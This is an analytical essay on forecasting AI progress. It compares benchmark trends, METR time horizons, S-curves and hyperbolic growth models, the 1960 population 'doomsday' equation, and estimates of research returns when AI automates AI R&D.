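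A curve with more adjustable constants can always follow past data more closely, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to AI models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until it ran out of models. The main score was the average error over the next six months. To check whether the winner depended on a single data point, Epoch AI also repeated the comparison leaving out one model at a time. Any other curve that won in at least 5% of these cases joined the group of best performers.

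Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the curve that performed best separated reasoning models from other models, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as for other models. This held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

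The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about what comes next. A trend line with a single bend predicts that the new pace will last, while a quadratic predicts that it will keep rising. Their predictions for the next six months can be almost the same, so a test over that period can't distinguish them, but their predictions for five years out would differ greatly.

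The acceleration may also be narrower than the three measures suggest. They consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, which suit reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike what companies have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

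### A single jump or a continuing acceleration

In November 2026, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued for the single bend. The overall ECI record began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but nostalgebraist found that only OpenAI's models had sped up then. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The industry record follows whichever company is ahead, so one speed-up at each company can look like an industry that keeps accelerating. If both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, there is no particular reason to expect another.

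The other common explanation for Anthropic's change is that AI agents now speed up the company's research, in which case the pace could keep rising. The ECI record alone can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's faster period covers only about a year of releases and either one would account for a steeper line over that year.

The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models changed far more on a different measure, log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed log-perplexity data that OpenAI released on 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. The models were tested on text from OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after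 that, seven times as fast.

The new slope may include a backlog of delayed progress, in which case extending it would overestimate future progress. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. If two years of delayed progress and six months of normal progress both appear within six months, the measured rate is five times the underlying one. That would account for most of the change. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that another explanation should have to be more convincing to replace it.

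The doubling time of METR's time horizons showed no similar change in 2026, staying at around four months. The two measures describe different parts of AI development, and on Lewis's view, neither has units known to represent equal steps in capability. A sevenfold change in one therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the other.

### Task lengths in real work at OpenAI and Google

All of these measures come from tests, and Naam argues that tests greatly exaggerate both how capable AI is at real work and how fast it is improving. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with those in the companies' internal work. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same models, converted from their ECI scores, were six to nine hours. Naam adds that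 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied.

OpenAI's own documents support the first claim. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes its agents' performance as uneven. The company acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's best figure at the time was about 40 hours.

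An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), sounds more impressive because it describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are consistent because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take three hours.

The gap in level is consistent with METR's own documentation. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

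The size of the gap depends on the success rate, though. At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is about 17 or 18 times OpenAI's implied horizon, compared with Naam's ratio of 33 at 80% success. Some of the difference could come from impossible tasks, which critics have raised as an objection to Naam's argument. Real assignments sometimes rest on a false assumption or need access that the agent lacks. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for any agent and β is 1 for the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible. Its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero however capable the agent is.

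Some of Naam's benchmark figures also look too high. One comparison uses a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, against the companies' 80% horizons. In November, METR measured a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, which would be only ten hours at 80% if β = 1.

Naam's second claim, about the rate, matters more for long-range forecasts but has much less evidence. According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. But at METR's rate of a doubling every 3.6 months, benchmark horizons grow only about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap would have grown only that much even if the horizon in real work had not grown at all. For the gap to triple, the benchmark horizon Naam used must have risen faster than METR's trend, perhaps because a major release came between the two dates or because Naam compared against a faster projection.

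Four months is also too short to establish a growth rate from data like these. Naam's ratios imply an internal horizon at OpenAI of 12 minutes in one comparison and 16 in another. A difference of that size at one end of the period would change the measured growth by 0.4 doublings, and METR's trend would produce only 1.1 doublings in four months.

A better reply to the claim about the rate is that the work itself changes. METR gives every model the same tasks, but employees choose what to delegate, and they hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. A three-hour task delegated in October may be harder for an AI than one delegated in June, even though both would take a person three hours. The internal horizon would then grow more slowly than the agents improve.

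Naam's concern about which tasks end up in benchmarks is still reasonable. Evaluators prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies train heavily on the same kind of task, so benchmark scores could well rise faster than performance on other work. Epoch AI's result for WeirdML is weak evidence for this. A fixed set of real assignments, repeated with each new model, would be a much better test than four months of delegated work. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's comparison also leaves out a company where METR has assessed the pace of progress from the inside.

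The company data are good evidence of a large gap in level, but they don't show whether growth rates also differ. The delay would be longer for more distant thresholds only if growth rates differed.

### Whether the trend is the start of an S-curve

All eight of Epoch AI's curves allow progress to continue forever. Growth in a new technology often slows as it approaches a limit, which produces an S-curve. The usual equation is the logistic:

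L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

K is the ceiling, M is the midpoint (where the quantity L gains the most per year), and W sets how spread out the curve is. The proportional growth rate is (1/W) × (1 − L/K), so it falls linearly as L rises. The rate is 1% below its starting value when L reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below when L reaches 10%.

Early data rarely distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. For example, two logistic curves for the time horizon could both start with a doubling time of 131 days but have ceilings of 400 and 40,000 hours. When the horizon reaches 40 hours, the doubling time is 146 days on the first curve and still 131 on the second. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, includes both. Yet the first curve never reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, while the second reaches it less than two and a half years after passing 40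 hours.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both points are correct and are reasons not to fit a logistic yet, but they don't show that there is no ceiling.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled the history of AI as the sum of several S-curves, one for each wave of technology. They fitted the model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and checked it against counts of AI papers from 2008 to 2023. The model showed the current wave growing fastest around 2024 and declining around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation started another. They concluded that a technological singularity, which they define as AI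 comprehensively surpassing humans, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The number of notable systems can level off while each new system is far better than the last. The data also end in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint, so they include none of the slowdown that the fit predicts. By Epoch AI's measures, capability growth sped up at about the time when Jin and colleagues expected the current wave to be growing fastest.

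The idea of overlapping S-curves is more useful than the dates. Reinforcement learning could be one such curve. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, noted that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget while that share is small, but only about as fast as the budget once the share is large.

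METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling equals almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not started by then. It could still come in 2027. If it did, a trend line fitted to models released since 2024 would show it only after several more releases, because most of the data points would still come from the period of fast growth.

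## Hyperbolic growth and the sensitivity of its end date

On an S-curve, growth slows as the quantity rises. Growth can also speed up as the quantity rises, if having more of something makes it easier to produce more still. A larger population has more people to invent better farming methods, for example, and better AI could do more of the research that improves AI. The usual equation for this kind of feedback is:

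dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the speed at the start. The feedback exponent p sets how strongly A affects its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is 2, the rate doubles whenever A doubles. If p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, although A still grows without limit.

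### Solving the equation

To find how long A takes to climb from 1 to a threshold H, first move everything involving A to one side:

A^(−p) dA = k dt

Integrating the left side from 1 to H and the right side from 0 to T then gives, for any p other than 1:

T = (H^(1−p) − 1) / (k(1 − p))

At p = 1 the integral is a logarithm, so T = ln H / k. This is the exponential formula from earlier, with a doubling time of ln 2 / k.

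When p is above 1, the solution is easier to read in this form:

T = (1 − H^(−(p−1))) / (k(p − 1))

As the threshold H rises, H^(−(p−1)) shrinks towards zero, so the time T to reach the threshold approaches 1/(k(p − 1)) but never exceeds it. This limit is the singularity date, and A passes every finite level before it.

The singularity date moves later without limit as p falls towards 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−(p−1)) times as long as the one before. At p = 1.2, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into a fairly short time. At p = 1.01, each is only 0.7% shorter, so the total time is much longer. Halving the gap between p and 1 doubles the time to the singularity. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so there is no singularity.

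The table gives waiting times in years when growth starts at a rate equivalent to doubling every six months (k = 1.386 a year).

| p | Thousandfold increase | Millionfold increase | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 53.6 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 21.5 | None |
| 0.99 | 5.2 | 10.7 | None |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 1.01 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 72 |
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
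| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Moving p from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the wait for a thousandfold increase by a factor of four, and the wait for a millionfold increase by a factor of 16. Under exponential growth, a 16-fold change in the wait would require a 16-fold change in the doubling time, but METR's January estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of only 2.2.

Close to p = 1, a small error δ in the exponent shifts the date by about δ(ln H)²/(2k). This shift grows with the square of the number of doublings left, while the shift from an error in the doubling time grows only in proportion to that number. In the table, an error of 0.01 in p moves the thousandfold date by about two months and the millionfold date by about eight.

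Well above p = 1, the date hardly depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase adds five years at p = 1, eight months at p = 1.2 and 16 days at p = 1.5. Forecasters who were sure that p was 1.5 and used the same k could disagree widely about what counts as AGI and still give almost the same date. They would still need to know p and k accurately, because the date is close to 1/(k(p − 1)) whichever threshold they choose.

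### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive economic growth are a trivial consequence of "knife edge conditions". If the relevant exponent is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually make growth fade, whereas if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. The forecast therefore seems to depend on a number that nobody could measure accurately enough to tell which side of 1 it falls on.

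This objection is a good one against forecasts of a singularity, but weaker against forecasts of a finite threshold. Raising p from 0.99 to 1.01 introduces a singularity 72 years away, but it shortens the wait for a millionfold increase only from 10.7 years to 9.3. AGI is a finite threshold, so a forecaster doesn't have to know whether p is above or below 1, but does have to know it to within a few hundredths if the threshold is a long way off.

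Uncertainty about p can make the average wait for the singularity infinite. Suppose k is known and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.2. The median singularity date is 7.2 years away. But there is a 10% chance that p is below 1.02, which puts the date more than 36 years away, and a 1% chance that it is below 1.002, which puts the date more than 360 years away. The chance of waiting at least ten times as long is only ten times smaller, so longer and longer waits keep adding to the average without limit. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average is infinite for a wide class of models in which p could be arbitrarily close to 1. By contrast, the average wait for a millionfold increase is less than ten years in this example, because the increase takes only ten years even if p = 1.

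Li and colleagues also point out that "doubling time" is ambiguous when growth is accelerating. In their example, p = 1.39 and the doubling time is 4.5 months. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up, and the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months. A forecaster who measures a doubling time over the past year and treats it as today's rate confuses these two meanings and gets a date that is too late.

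### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

The power law is only one possible form of feedback, and Ord asks which results depend on it. Suppose A rises at some other rate f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the length of the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive throughout. For a power law, the total is finite whenever p is above 1. So in the models economists usually apply to AI research, all super-exponential growth has a singularity date.

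That isn't true of other equations. Ord's example is:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the proportional growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and more than 10²⁰ after three. Slightly stronger feedback, such as A(log A)², does produce a singularity.

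Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers working on better AI and they learn from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this case is narrow, since it would easily fail if researchers duplicated each other's work or ran out of easy ideas.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, build and train the improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

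A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, however large the improvements are. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, growth in continuous time reaches a singularity after one unit of time. If instead each generation takes one unit of time and adds A² all at once, A has only doubled by then. It reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and over three million in the next four generations, but it is still finite at any date, because only finitely many generations have passed and each has added a finite amount.

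A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the sum grows without limit and there is no singularity, however much A multiplies each time. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is about 101 years and there can be a singularity at the end of that time. A only needs to increase without limit, which it does even if each generation adds just 1.

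Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers improve the computers they run on. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so the singularity arrives after four years.

If no generation can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but every later one takes a month. Speed then rises a millionfold in just over five years, compared with just under four in Solomonoff's version and 40 if the doubling time had stayed at two years. The limit therefore removes the singularity but delays the millionfold increase by only about a year.

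Li and colleagues also use a continuous equation in which improvements take effect only after a fixed delay. They find that any such delay prevents a singularity, so the conclusion doesn't depend on dividing progress into separate generations.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the current technology for printing computer chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of an AI model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a model good, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. On this view, growth during an intelligence explosion would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stopped falling, and level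 off as A approached a ceiling. A hyperbola could describe only the accelerating phase well.

### What a finite record can reveal

Ord gives an example in which growth rates rise from 10% to 20% to 30% a month and so on, without a singularity. In this case, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, so it increases by a factor of about 1,300 in the first year and by a factor of billions in the second.

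A hyperbola can also start at 10% a month and reach 30% two months later, but it passes through 15% at the midpoint instead of 20%, and it becomes infinite one month after reaching 30%. A forecaster would have to rely on a single reading of 15% or 20% to tell whether a singularity will come next month or not at all, and measures of AI progress are much noisier than that five-point difference.

A longer record may not help. Suppose growth actually follows dA/dt = A log A, and a forecaster observes the whole climb from A = 1,000 to A = 1,000,000. Over that range log A doubles, and so does A^0.1, so the forecaster would estimate the exponent p at about 1.1 and wrongly predict a singularity. Whether a singularity exists depends on f(A) at levels that nobody has reached yet, so Ord concludes that no finite stretch of data can confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the equation.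 An exponent above 1 in the data is still evidence for a singularity, but only limited evidence.

It is easier to establish that growth is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues model progress as a series of separate improvements and ask how many an observer has to see to tell a steady arrival rate from a rising one. By their formula, if each improvement raises capability by 5% and p is 1.39, a 5% error rate requires about 45 improvements, which together multiply capability by about nine. This is the best case, in which the observer already knows both the starting rate and how fast it would rise under acceleration, and sees every improvement as it happens, whereas real observers see occasional model releases.

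### The population singularity of November 2026

Hyperbolic extrapolation has a long enough history to check against events. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot extrapolated the growth of world population to a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains, they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. The curve was:

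N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Because the power is so close to 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves. In dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p is about 2, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Von Foerster and colleagues expected this because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. Most other animals compete for limited food and space, so crowding slows their growth.

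Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster didn't expect a literal doomsday and thought some form of control would keep the population within bounds. The world population on that day was a little over eight billion.

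The formula worked well for decades after its publication. Gibbs cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says it first lost accuracy in about 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula then failed rapidly, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000, 10.9 billion for 2010 and 27 billion for 2020.

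Yet the feedback had broken down about 25 years before the population totals showed it. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives only about 1.7% for 1968, so population was then growing faster than predicted and moved ahead of the predicted totals. It was still ahead in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. By 1993 the formula required growth of 2.9% a year, and the lead was shrinking. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem much earlier.

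The cause was that people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for. For most of history, better technology mainly led to more people, who produced more technology. Roodman writes that in the last century or so, families in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards rose, which weakened the link from technology to population.

The fitted date was also less certain than its margin of error of five and a half years implied, because that margin assumes that the curve has the right form and that only random errors in the estimates matter. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive chart of the same data, points out that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99, which corresponds to lowering p from about 2.01 to 1.85. This is a judgement by eye, and a statistical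 test might well prefer the original curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The researchers put their own accuracy at about ten years. The error shrinks as the date approaches, but in all four cases it is between roughly a seventh and a quarter of the time remaining.

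Li and colleagues prove a similar result about random timing. In their model, the forecast error remains a constant fraction of the time left as the singularity approaches, even if the forecaster knows p and k exactly. With p = 1.39, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected time left if each step of progress doubles capability, but only 10% if each step improves it by 5%, because many small delays average out.

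### World output as one curve or several

Economic output is a more natural test than population because it could keep growing through rising incomes after families became smaller. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), both population and output per person grew hyperbolically until 1973, so total output grew roughly as the square of population. If population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), output is proportional to 1/(t* − t)². The exponent p is 2 for population and 1.5 for output, but both have the same singularity date, t*.

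Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The estimates rise from $1.6 billion, the subsistence needs of four million people, to about $74 trillion. Random shocks such as wars and plagues have lasting effects in the model, as cost shocks do in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs. Unlike in their model, the growth rate can also rise with output.

Random shocks can move the end date by thousands of years. In 20 simulated histories that all began in 10,000 BCE, one economy became infinite by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range includes random shocks and uncertainty about the model's constants, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

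David Roodman fitted his model of economic growth to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell in the predicted distribution. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the distribution. After 2000, world output took 19 years to double, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043.

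The same post explains why growth might have stopped accelerating without the theory being wrong. If new ideas get harder to find, an economy needs a growing number of researchers just to keep its growth rate constant. Output can accelerate only if higher output leads to more people, and that link has weakened since about 1880. The post concludes that such theories predict both the earlier acceleration and the steadier growth since. This explanation is sensible, but it means the historical curve can't simply be extended. Something else would have to restore the feedback, and some forecasters give that role to AI systems that do research.

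*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), a technical version of the work, still gives 2047 as the median. Roodman contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, because constant growth requires p to be exactly 1 and nothing in the theory keeps it there.

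Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models much the same history as a series of exponential modes, each with a constant growth rate. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and now doubles about every 15 years in an industrial economy. Growth looks hyperbolic over the long run because each mode is much faster than the last. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials.

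The comparison favours the exponentials, since four of them have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognised period, and Hanson says it seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. A second version combines three exponentials in a more flexible way and has an error of 1.7%, but its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, whereas output has recently taken 19 years to double. In Hanson's favour, a steady exponential describes the period since 1990 better than a hyperbola does.

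The two readings lead to quite different forecasts. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the choice as between continuous acceleration and the arrival of fundamentally new growth modes. If growth is hyperbolic, its rate rises visibly before anything dramatic happens, whereas if Hanson is right, growth can look steady until a new mode takes over.

Hanson estimated when the next transition might happen by assuming that it would resemble an earlier one. A model that summed four exponentials gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode the current one resembled, and a new doubling time of between about two and a half weeks and four years. With so few past transitions, these are illustrations more than estimates. Hanson also thought that a new mode might be detectable early, as a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate.

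### Accuracy over a limited range

A hyperbolic model has to stop fitting before its singularity date, but Ord argues that it can still be useful, because exponential models fail eventually too. A hyperbola is a good model if it predicts a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives. It may fit for only a short time, but the quantity can grow by many orders of magnitude in that time.

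The population formula partly supports this reply. It predicted five billion people for late 1989, and the United Nations announced that figure in 1987. It predicted six billion for 1996, about three years early. But it predicted eight billion for 2003, which was 19 years early, and it predicted ten billion, which the world still hasn't reached, for 2008. The formula would have served a forecaster very well for a threshold of five or six billion and very badly for ten billion, although those thresholds are less than 20 years apart on the fitted curve.

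A forecast of AGI from a hyperbola depends on whether AGI comes before or after the feedback driving the growth weakens. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth well before any singularity, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen for AI research. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population data, accurate to about 7%, but the population growth rate peaked eight years after they published.

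## Whether AI research done by AI makes progress exponential or hyperbolic

World population fell behind its hyperbola after higher output stopped leading to more people. AI could restore that kind of feedback, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, and a company can run as many copies of a system as its computers allow. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that once AI can do such research as well as an expert, at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ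 now.

A growing workforce speeds up progress only if it grows fast enough to make up for research getting harder. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two effects.

### The model behind the exponent

The economist Charles Jones published the semi-endogenous growth model in 1995. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually software efficiency, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponents λ and β describe different kinds of diminishing returns.

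- λ measures duplication among researchers who work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.4, they make only 32% more, because they repeat each other's work or struggle to coordinate.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.32, the same researchers' proportional rate of progress falls by 20% each time efficiency doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down whenever β is above zero. Ord shows what changes when AI does all the research. Labour then equals computing power C multiplied by efficiency A, and substituting CA for L gives:

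dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, this is the hyperbolic growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, then r is 1.25 and p is 1.08. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which raises the growth rate by 32%. Harder problems then lower it by 20%. The growth rate ends up about 6% higher, so the next doubling takes slightly less time.

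The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on β, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is still 1.25 but p is 1.2. With an initial doubling time of six months, the singularity date is then 3.6 years away, compared with nine years when p is 1.08.

Ord points out that this is a model of a growing quantity of AI labour, not of smarter AI. Companies could work on both, so the model may understate how fast capabilities would rise.

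### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The model implies that this ratio equals r when efficiency grows at a steady rate, because growth in effort is then exactly offsetting the rising difficulty of research. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) estimated r from the histories of several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts their estimates at around 1.25. It sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, but treats β as uncertain by about a factor of ten. If that range is centred on 0.32, β runs from about 0.1 to 1, and r from 4 down to 0.4.

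Later estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, more cautiously call this kind of runaway feedback loop plausible, based on research on economic growth models.

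Most of this evidence comes from outside the leading AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the available data on those companies. Their staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and computing for two thirds, effort has grown roughly threefold a year. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold, which puts r at about 1, to tenfold, which puts it at about 2.1.

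That calculation is crude, because the chip figure covers every use of chips and nobody has published how much computing the companies use to run AI researchers. But it shows that outsiders are uncertain enough about one input that r could be anywhere from the borderline to well above it.

The value of r has a large effect on a forecast. Suppose AI has automated all the research, computing power is constant, λ is 0.4, and efficiency starts out doubling every six months. A thousandfold gain in efficiency then takes 2.1 years if r is 4, 3.8 years if r is 1.25, and 75 years if r is 0.4. All three values of r lie within the range that *GATE* allows.

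Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) examined past returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues note that Eth and Davidson reached the same conclusion as Erdil and co-authors, that progress would not accelerate without a further feedback loop. Eth and Davidson had in mind the loop created when AI does the research. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. That estimate is reasonable because the plausible range for the returns extends far on both sides of 1.

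Even if r is above 1, the size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), it also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how far software is from its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into one year.

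### Whether labour can replace computing power

The derivation of p assumes that research needs only labour. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so more researchers with the same computers might just wait longer for their turn. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

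A simple way to include experiments is the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which research effort equals L^a × E^(1−a), where L is labour, E is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. If E is fixed, doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^a, so progress accelerates only if a × r is above 1. This requires r above 2 if labour and experiments matter equally, and above 3 if labour counts for a third. Of the estimates for AI companies above, only those with efficiency growing about tenfold a year put r above 2, and none puts it above 3.

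The Cobb–Douglas formula may overstate how much extra labour can speed up research, because it assumes that labour can make up for missing computing power without limit. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total research effort. If labour and experiments start out equally important, and labour then grows without limit while experiments stay fixed, research effort can rise at most twofold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if σ is 0.8, and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. A fairly small difference in σ could therefore determine whether a shortage of computing power stops an acceleration almost at once or only after enormous gains.

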